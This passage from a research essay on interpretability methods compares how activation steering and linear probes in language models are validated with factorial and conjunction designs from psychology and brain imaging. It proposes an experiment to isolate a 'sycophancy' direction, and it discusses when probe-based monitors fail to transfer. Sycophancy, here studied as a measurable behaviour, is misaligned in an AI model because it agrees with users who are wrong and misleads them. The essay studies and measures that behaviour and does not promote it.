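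Some behaviours also change more easily under steering than others. The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the behaviour being steered explained 5% to 15%. A rise in initiative is therefore weak evidence about any particular direction if most directions change initiative. Comparing each side effect with the usual change in that behaviour would be fairer than using a fixed ratio of 1.5.

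Steering can also weaken abilities that researchers did not measure when they chose its settings. Raj chose settings intended to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three benchmarks. Accuracy on a fourth benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, still fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

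How specific a direction seems also depends on the layer and strength at which researchers add it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mostly tests directions for concrete concepts such as Paris, not behaviours. The Paris direction passes only if adding it raises the probability of words related to Paris relative to words for a matched concept, such as Tokyo. The Tokyo direction must also do the opposite, and random directions must do neither.

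Wu and colleagues also standardise the strength. Researchers often multiply a direction by the same number in every model, although both the direction and the activations vary in length. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, adding the raw direction shifted activations by anywhere between 12% and 27% of their own length. The alternative is

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

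where $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, so $c = 0.25$ always means a shift of a quarter of the activation's length.

The choice of layer and strength made a large difference. With both fixed in advance, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25% to 88% across the Qwen3 models, with no clear relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on the others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The best layer was always about 80% of the way through the model, while the fixed layer had been two thirds of the way through. Stronger steering helped up to a point, then degraded the output.

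These controls show that most of the directions do more than disrupt the model, but they don't fully separate a concept from the words for it. Some of the sentences used to build each direction name the concept, and the test measures the probability of words such as "Paris" and "France". Comparing Paris only with Tokyo is also a much narrower check than scoring 66 other behaviours. To address side effects convincingly, a researcher would combine the two approaches by choosing the layer and strength on separate data, then comparing the direction with random ones across many behaviours, including the most likely confounds.

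### Steered activations and natural ones

If a direction represents a behaviour, adding it should put the model in something like the state it reaches when it shows the behaviour without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors. A function vector is the average of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, not a difference of means.

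Each prompt had ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a question. The researchers also made a version with the examples' answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt. The table gives the average gain for the right answer over an alternative, as a share of the gain from copying in the unshuffled prompt's activations at every remaining layer.

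| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at every remaining layer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same length as the chosen one | 0.665 | −0.028 |
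| Random direction, same length as the chosen one | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At its chosen strength, the function vector worked well, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Both the vector at natural size and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect. Steering therefore succeeded without recreating the natural activation at that layer. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well, so success there was not specific to the task.

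Shih and colleagues examined only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked there. The natural state might also be spread over several tokens or build up over several layers. Copying one activation would then fail even if that activation were part of the state.

Not all directions need such large additions. In the NormBank experiment, Gao and colleagues added only 0.8 times the mean difference and still got a large effect. In the datasets where steering worked best for Braun, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, so adding the average once changes the activations less than switching between two typical paired prompts does. Researchers can easily report the size of the addition relative to the natural difference, and a direction that works only at many times the natural size deserves suspicion.

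Another experiment by Shih and colleagues gives an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to follow a series of moves between eight states and to write down the state after each move. They then edited the activation at one written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the text. If the model uses this activation to track the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state. The model did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a particular answer.

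Behaviours such as sycophancy have no exact rules like these, but researchers can still test whether the effect of steering changes with the prompt as the behaviour would. If a direction makes a model agree with the user, adding it should make the model answer 5 when the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and 7 when the user believes it is 7. If it only makes the model less accurate, the wrong answers should match the user's belief less often.

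## Designs that could separate a behaviour from its confounds

Comparing the effect of steering when the user believes 5 with its effect when the user believes 7 is a small factorial experiment. Most of the designs that psychologists and brain-imaging researchers adopted after plain subtraction also vary more than one feature of a situation.

### Varying factors within one task

Donders compared different tasks, so he needed a theory of how people do each one. Sternberg's additive-factor method keeps the task the same. The researcher varies factors that should make one of its processes faster or slower without adding, removing or replacing any process. As Sternberg sets out the logic, suppose that two processes run one after the other, and that factor $F$ influences only one of them and factor $G$ only the other. With $u(F)$ and $v(G)$ for their mean durations,

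$$
\begin{aligned}
\overline{RT}(F, G) &= u(F) + v(G) \\
\overline{RT}(F_2, G_2) - \overline{RT}(F_1, G_1) &= [u(F_2) - u(F_1)] + [v(G_2) - v(G_1)]
\end{aligned}
$$

Changing both factors then has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects.

*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an example in which people named the colour of a printed word while trying to ignore the word's meaning. The experimenters varied how saturated the colour was and whether the word matched it. Both factors substantially affected reaction time, and their effects were additive. This fits a process with two stages, one that identifies the colour and takes longer when the colour is pale, and one that retrieves and says the colour's name and takes longer when the word conflicts with it.

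Stafford and Gurney claimed in 2011 that a single process could also produce additive effects. Sternberg replies that their own simulation does not. At five levels of saturation, the simulation took 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units of time longer with a conflicting word than with a neutral one, whereas additivity requires these differences to be equal. But he accepts that additive effects support the idea of separate stages without implying it.

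The method does not depend on the assumption of pure insertion because the researcher adds nothing to the task. A researcher could apply it to a language model by giving every prompt the same instruction and varying how sure the user sounds and how hard the question is. Extracting persona vectors is closer to Donders's approach because it involves replacing the whole instruction, which may give the model a different task.

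A factorial design needs every combination of the factors, as in the four-task test of pure insertion. In 2011, Friston and Price called factorial designs the mainstay of brain imaging and reported that their own unit had hardly used anything simpler for nearly a decade. Their search of a medical database found 1,854 brain-imaging papers that mentioned "interaction" and 1,615 that mentioned "subtraction". These counts are weak evidence of how common factorial designs were, because many papers use the word "interaction" without crossing any factors. In the same journal issue, Sternberg wrote that factorial experiments were relatively rare in studies of brain activation. Factorial designs had clearly become respectable, but their use probably varied between laboratories.

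### What several contrasts have in common

A researcher who can't find one good baseline can use several imperfect ones. Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, proposed using two or more pairs of tasks whose only common difference is the one of interest, and looking for brain areas that are active in every comparison. When they applied this to naming words, objects, letters and colours, all four activated parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes, the left thalamus and the middle of the cerebellum, which they associated with retrieving the sound of a name.

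Price and Friston say that this method, called conjunction, does not depend on pure insertion, but that is true only if the interactions differ between the pairs. If retrieving a name changed how people see words, objects, letters and colours in the same way, the change would appear in all four comparisons. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) therefore recommends combining conjunction with a factorial design, so that researchers can also measure the interactions.

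Researchers later disagreed about what passing a conjunction test shows. Widely used software took the weakest effect at each location and compared it with what chance would produce if none of the effects were real. *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) pointed out that passing this test shows only that at least one effect is real, although many researchers took it to mean that all of them were.

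The gap between the two conclusions is large. If each of four independent comparisons passes a threshold with probability $p$, all four pass with probability $p^4$. The test therefore reached the usual 5% level when every comparison had a $p$-value below $0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$. If three effects were strong and the fourth did not exist, the test would still be significant about 47% of the time. Nichols and colleagues instead require each comparison to be significant on its own.

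In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) conceded the point about false positives but considered the stricter test very conservative. They suggested a compromise for contrasts that differ in kind. If $u$ of the contrasts share some uninteresting effect, showing that more than $u$ of them have real effects is enough.

Conjunction tests suit activation directions well. A researcher could build separate sycophancy directions from arithmetic, political opinions, comments on users' poems and medical questions, then look for what they share. If the sycophantic replies about poems and politics are also warmer in tone, warmth could explain two of the four effects, so Friston and colleagues' rule requires at least three to be real. The researcher has to know about the warmth to set that threshold, and if warmth is a confound in all four sets, no conjunction test will remove it.

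### Changing a factor by degrees

Testing a factor at two levels can show whether it has an effect, but showing how the effect grows takes a graded design, which uses more levels. Friston and Price describe one that varies word frequency and tests whether it affects naming more than reading. Sternberg notes that extra levels also help show whether departures from additivity are systematic or noise.

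For sycophancy, the user might offer no opinion, a guess, a fairly confident answer or a certain one. Suppose that the average dot products with a sycophancy direction were 0, 1, 2 and 3. The direction would then follow the pressure on the model to agree. With 0, 3, 3 and 3, it would more likely detect that the user had stated any opinion at all. A contrast between no opinion and a certain one gives a difference of 3 in both cases. (The grades need several wordings each, because "I'm certain" differs from "I'd guess" in more than confidence.)

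### Training in one condition and testing in another

A probe can be trained in one condition and tested in another, for example on the same kinds of reasoning in a new format. This is a harder test than using held-out examples of the same kind, which share the confounds of the training examples. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (2026) found that differences in task format completely explained how its probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The probes had reached 100% balanced accuracy in cross-validation, and a permutation test had ruled out chance.

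Neuroscientists use this test to find out whether the brain represents something abstractly. The best-known example is from Bernardi and colleagues (2020). In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Benna describes activity patterns in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of monkeys that encode several variables at once and still generalise to new examples.

Learning can produce this kind of generalisation. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* used blue and green to signal two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki in another. Early in learning, cells' context preferences in the two sets were not significantly correlated ($r = -0.15$). Later the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set worked on the other.

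The success of such a transfer depends on the angle between two simple effects. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, split a network's average activations into two main effects and an interaction, all at right angles to one another. If $\nu$ is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the main effect, the cosine between the simple effects is

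$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

When the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, its error rate in the new condition is approximately

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $u$ is the simple effect in the new condition, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores there, and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. If $\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma$ is 2, the error rate is about 2% when the two effects are parallel, 16% when their cosine is 0.5 and 50% when they are at right angles. The formula assumes that the researcher moves the threshold to the midpoint of the new condition. A monitor that keeps its old threshold can do much worse, as in the earlier example with two formats.

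Probes often transfer only partially. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others, but accuracy was higher on the phenomenon they were trained on, by about 14% at the critical part of the sentence and about 7% at the end. Yang and colleagues prove that two common kinds of nonlinear unit make simple effects less parallel. When they removed the nonlinear step in Gemma 4, the effects became more parallel and probes transferred better.

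There is also some evidence that parallel effects are useful to a model. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) trained a model only to arrange its activations more regularly, not to predict the task's text, and the model's performance on inference improved. But a probe for a confound present in both conditions, such as warmth, will transfer just as well.

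### The dispute over localisers

Researchers who extract a direction from one set of prompts and use it on another are using an approach that brain-imaging researchers argued about in 2006. The same brain region lies in a slightly different place in each person, so many researchers first ran a separate scan, called a functional localiser, to find it. For example, they might compare responses to faces and objects to find each person's face area, then measure that area's response in the main experiment.

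*A critique of functional localisers* describes localisers as cells taken out of a factorial design. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defends them, mainly because they provide independent data. Independence matters because a researcher who searches for the spot with the largest effect and then reports the effect at that spot counts the same noise twice.

One example is a brain region that responded more to scenes than to faces or single objects. After locating it, the researchers ran a second experiment with furnished rooms, the same rooms without furniture, and the furniture rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, which suggests it was responding to the layout rather than the objects.

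Counting noise twice is a serious problem with activations because they have so many dimensions. Suppose that 250 activation differences contain only independent noise, with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Each difference is part of the average, so its dot product with the average will be about $4096/250 \approx 16$, with a standard deviation of about 4. Noise alone would therefore make nearly all 250 pairs appear to shift the right way. The error is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer dimensions, but testing whether a direction works still requires new pairs.

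Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that researchers should not use an effect to select a region and then test the same effect there. In a balanced factorial design, they can select with one main effect and test the other main effects and the interactions, which are statistically independent of it if the noise is normally distributed with equal variance in each cell. Friston and Henson also argued that setting data aside for a localiser wastes statistical power. Saxe and colleagues objected that a full factorial design uses scanning time on conditions nobody is interested in.

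Friston and Henson's main objection was that a separate localiser assumes the region's preference does not depend on context. If people see faces during a memory task in the localiser but do something else in the main experiment, the researcher cannot separate the response to faces from its interaction with the task. The same problem arises when a direction is estimated in one prompt format and used in another. In the earlier invented example, a behaviour shifted activations by $(2, 1)$ in format 0 and $(1, 2)$ in format 1. Both shifts have length 2.24, but the format 1 shift measures only 1.79 along the direction from format 0. A researcher would conclude that the behaviour was 20% weaker in format 1, when only the direction of the shift had changed.

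Language models make it easy to satisfy both sides. A researcher can run every cell of the factorial design on two separate sets of questions and wordings, extracting directions from one set and measuring their effects on the other. Saxe and colleagues themselves preferred this combination to either method alone. Their worry about extra conditions matters less with language models, because each one only takes more computing time.

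### Counting processes

Even a well-run factorial experiment may not reveal how many processes produced its results. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that with a single measurement, one process can produce the same pattern as two. For example, the one process might respond only to the sum $E = F + G$ of two factors, $F$ and $G$, that are each 0 or 1.

| How the one process responds to $E$ | $F=0, G=0$ | $F=1, G=0$ | $F=0, G=1$ | $F=1, G=1$ | Pattern |
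|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Additive |
| With the square of $E$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Interaction |
| Most strongly at $E = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Crossover interaction |

In the bottom row, $F$ raises the response when $G$ is 0 and lowers it when $G$ is 1, even though only one process is involved.

Henson proposes taking at least two measurements. If each measurement always rises, or always falls, as the output of a process increases, a single process cannot produce certain patterns of results. One is a reversed association, where both measurements rise between the first and second levels of a factor, but one rises and the other falls between the second and third levels. Another is a pair of selective effects, where two factors each change a different measurement and leave the other unchanged.

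Sternberg describes a clear case of selective effects, from an experiment by Seth Roberts in which rats pressed a lever for food. When food became available after 40 seconds instead of 20, pressing peaked 20 seconds later, but the peak rate hardly changed (a fall of 1.3 ± 2.5 presses per minute). When food came on 80% of trials instead of 20%, the peak rate rose by 42 presses per minute, but the time of the peak moved by only about a second. Timing and the rate of pressing therefore seem to depend on separate processes.

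Activations may not satisfy Henson's assumption that each measurement only rises or only falls with the output of a process, even though they seem to meet his requirement easily by providing thousands of measurements at once. Suppose a model stores one quantity $x$, such as how confident the user is, as the pair of numbers $(x, x^2)$. When $x$ goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the first number rises throughout, while the second falls and then rises, so a single quantity produces a reversed association. Henson discusses a similar objection about brain cells that each respond best to one tone. With 4,096 dimensions to choose from, a researcher will also find some pair that shows almost any pattern, unless they choose the measurements beforehand or on separate data.

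In a network, the extra process may also lie upstream of where the researcher measured its effect. Henson notes that if the connections run both ways, it could be anywhere in the network. The location is easier to narrow down in a language model because information flows only forwards through its layers and tokens while it processes a given text, so a difference must arise at or before the point where the researcher finds it. Researchers can therefore realistically look for a part of the activation that only one factor changes and find where it first appears, but they can't realistically count the processes behind it.

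### A factorial design for sycophancy

The design below is an original proposal, and its outcomes are hypothetical. It uses simple questions with two candidate answers. For example, a user asks for 18 − 12 and gives either 5 or 6 as the answer. The researcher then supplies the reply, also either 5 or 6, and records the activation there.

Let $A$ be +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and let $U$ be +1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. The reply is true when $A$ and $U$ have the same sign, so its truth is simply their product, $AU$. The average activation in each cell is

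$$h = m + aA + uU + tAU$$

where $m$ is the overall mean, $a$ the contribution of agreement, $u$ that of the user's being right and $t$ that of the reply's being true.

| | Reply agrees | Reply disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | $m + a + u + t$ | $m - a + u - t$ |
| User is wrong | $m + a - u - t$ | $m - a - u + t$ |

Most sycophancy pairs come from the bottom row. Subtracting its right-hand cell from its left-hand cell gives $2(a - t)$, which combines the effect of agreeing and the effect of saying something false.

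Using all four cells separates $a$ from $t$ but does not isolate sycophancy. Suppose the model has a special sycophantic process that adds $s$ only when the reply agrees with a user who is wrong. The estimates of $a$ and $t$ then become $a + s/4$ and $t - s/4$. Any value of $s$ fits the data equally well if $a$ and $t$ change to compensate, because four averages cannot determine five unknowns. The four-cell experiments on kinds of sycophancy therefore could not rule out ordinary agreement combined with a false answer.

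A third factor provides the missing comparison. Let $P$ be +1 if the opinion is the user's and −1 if it belongs to someone who will not see the reply. Two prompts can use almost the same words:

- "I think the answer is 5. My colleague, who isn't here, has no opinion."
- "My colleague, who isn't here, thinks the answer is 5. I have no opinion."

$A$ now means that the reply agrees with the stated opinion, and $U$ that this opinion is right. Eight cells allow eight terms:

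$$h = m + aA + uU + tAU + pP + cAP + wUP + dAUP$$

Let $D(U, P)$ be the activation when the reply agrees minus the activation when it disagrees. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
D(U, P) &= 2(a + tU + cP + dUP) \\
D(-1, +1) - D(-1, -1) &= 4(c - d) \\
D(+1, +1) - D(+1, -1) &= 4(c + d)
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle line compares agreeing with the user's false opinion to agreeing with the colleague's. Both replies are false and agree with someone, so $a$ and $t$ cancel, as does any effect of repeating a number already in the prompt. The bottom line makes the same comparison for true opinions.

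If the model has a process for agreeing with the user whether the user is right or wrong, both differences equal that process's contribution. If the process operates only when the user's claim is false, the middle line gives $s$ and the bottom line gives zero.

As an invented example, let $a = (3, 0, 0)$, $t = (0, 2, 0)$, $c = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d = 0$. The usual pairs, in which the user is wrong, give $D(-1, +1) = (6, -4, 2)$. The colleague's version gives $(6, -4, -2)$, and subtracting it from the usual difference leaves $(0, 0, 4)$. The usual direction has a cosine of 0.27 with this remainder, so it mostly reflects agreement and falsehood, though it would probably still steer the model towards agreeing with users.

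The researcher also has to balance the answers, or "6" will always be the true reply. Pairing 18 − 12 with 18 − 13 balances them exactly, because both questions can offer 5 and 6 as options and each option is right once. Half the questions should be hard and half easy, to test pure insertion.

Every cell then needs several framings and answer encodings, because Noël's evaluation directions changed greatly with the framing, and much of the steering effect that Gao and colleagues measured followed the answer letter. A reasonable start would be to combine ten ways of attributing the opinion with four encodings: a numeral, a number word, and the letters A and B assigned both ways. When the reply is a letter, the user should still state the opinion as a number, so that the model can agree without repeating what the user wrote.

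### What the results would mean

Each of the five assumptions behind subtraction predicts a different result.

| Assumption | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An added process leaves the others unchanged | Harder questions shift the activation equally in all eight cells | The shift depends on whether the reply agrees with the user |
| Only the behaviour differs | The usual direction has a cosine near 1 with $c - d$ | The usual direction lies mostly along $a - t$ |
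| The label names one process | $d$ is close to zero, so agreeing with the user has the same effect whether the user is right or wrong | $d$ is large and points away from $c$ |
| Wording does not matter | Separate framings and encodings give nearly the same $c - d$ | $c - d$ changes direction with the framing or encoding |
| A steering effect reveals content | Adding $c - d$ increases agreement with the user's opinion but not with the colleague's | It increases agreement with anyone, or favours a particular letter or number |

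The last row needs a separate steering experiment in which the model writes its own replies to new questions. The third row tests only one way the label could be too broad. Testing for praise, for instance, would require a separate factor.

If $c$ and $d$ are both close to zero, the model does not distinguish agreeing with the user from agreeing with an absent colleague, at least at that layer and token. The usual pairs would then give a direction for agreeing with a false opinion, whoever holds it. This direction might still be useful as a monitor, but it would be wrong to call it "sycophancy".

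### Measuring the size of an interaction

Several of these results depend on whether a vector is close to zero, and noise tends to make estimated vectors longer than the true ones. Suppose the true interaction $d$ has length 1 and the estimate has a random error of about 0.05 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The squared length of the error is then about $4096 \times 0.0025 \approx 10$, so the estimate has a length of about 3.4, compared with about 3.2 if $d$ were zero.

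The solution is to estimate the interaction twice, from separate halves of the data, and take the dot product of the two estimates. With $\hat d_1 = d + e_1$ and $\hat d_2 = d + e_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat d_1\rVert^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_1\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\hat d_1 \cdot \hat d_2] = \lVert d\rVert^2$$

When two estimates have independent errors, the product of those errors averages to zero in the dot product. Squaring a single estimate multiplies its error by itself, which biases the result upward. The dot product can be negative when the interaction is small, and the researcher should keep negative values because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

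The same method corrects a cosine. If $x$ and $y$ are the directions from two framings, and the subscripts again mark separate halves of the questions, then

$$\cos(x, y) \approx \frac{\hat x_1 \cdot \hat y_2}{\sqrt{(\hat x_1 \cdot \hat x_2)(\hat y_1 \cdot \hat y_2)}}$$

This avoids mistaking noise for a difference between framings, although it becomes unstable when either direction is very weak.

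Measuring what holds across wordings requires two halves that share no questions and no framings. If they share framings, the dot product includes the effects of the shared wording as part of the interaction. Comparing this split with one that separates only the questions shows how much the wording contributes.

The researcher should set a limit in advance below which an interaction is small enough to ignore, perhaps a tenth of the length of the main effect. Sternberg recommends borrowing equivalence tests from drug research, where the burden of proof is on whoever claims that two drugs have the same effect. Here the researcher could claim that agreement has the same effect for true and false opinions only if the whole confidence interval for the interaction lies below the limit.

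### The cost, and what remains uncertain

With 100 questions, ten framings, four encodings and eight cells, the experiment needs 32,000 short runs of the model, compared with 500 for each of Braun's directions. Storing the activations at one token from all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat for every run would take only about 8.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The increase in runs is partly unavoidable. With $N$ runs and a variance of $\sigma^2$ within each cell, a difference between two cells has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. The three-way difference $8d$ combines all eight cells and has a variance of $64\sigma^2/N$, so it needs 16 times as many runs for the same precision. Using the same questions in every cell removes some of this noise.

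Writing the prompts will probably take more effort than running them, because every framing has to sound natural in all eight cells and make clear whose opinion it is. For some behaviours, the researcher won't be able to fill every cell. Crossing harmfulness with refusal, for example, requires replies that comply with harmful requests, which a well-trained model rarely writes.

The sycophancy design fills all its cells only because the researcher supplies the replies. The activations therefore reflect how the model processes a sycophantic reply, which may differ from how it writes one. Testing the direction on the model's own replies would help, but the cells would be very uneven in size because models rarely contradict a user who is right.

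The design also cannot distinguish a process for agreeing with the user from one for contradicting the user. If contradicting the user adds $k$ to the activation, $c$ changes by $-k/4$, the same change that a process for agreeing would cause if it added $-k$. A third kind of reply that takes no side, such as "I'd need to check", would help separate them. If the activation for this reply is close to the one for contradicting, the model does something distinctive when it agrees with the user. If it is close to the one for agreeing, the model does something distinctive when it contradicts the user, and subtracting a "sycophancy direction" would mean adding a direction for contradicting people.
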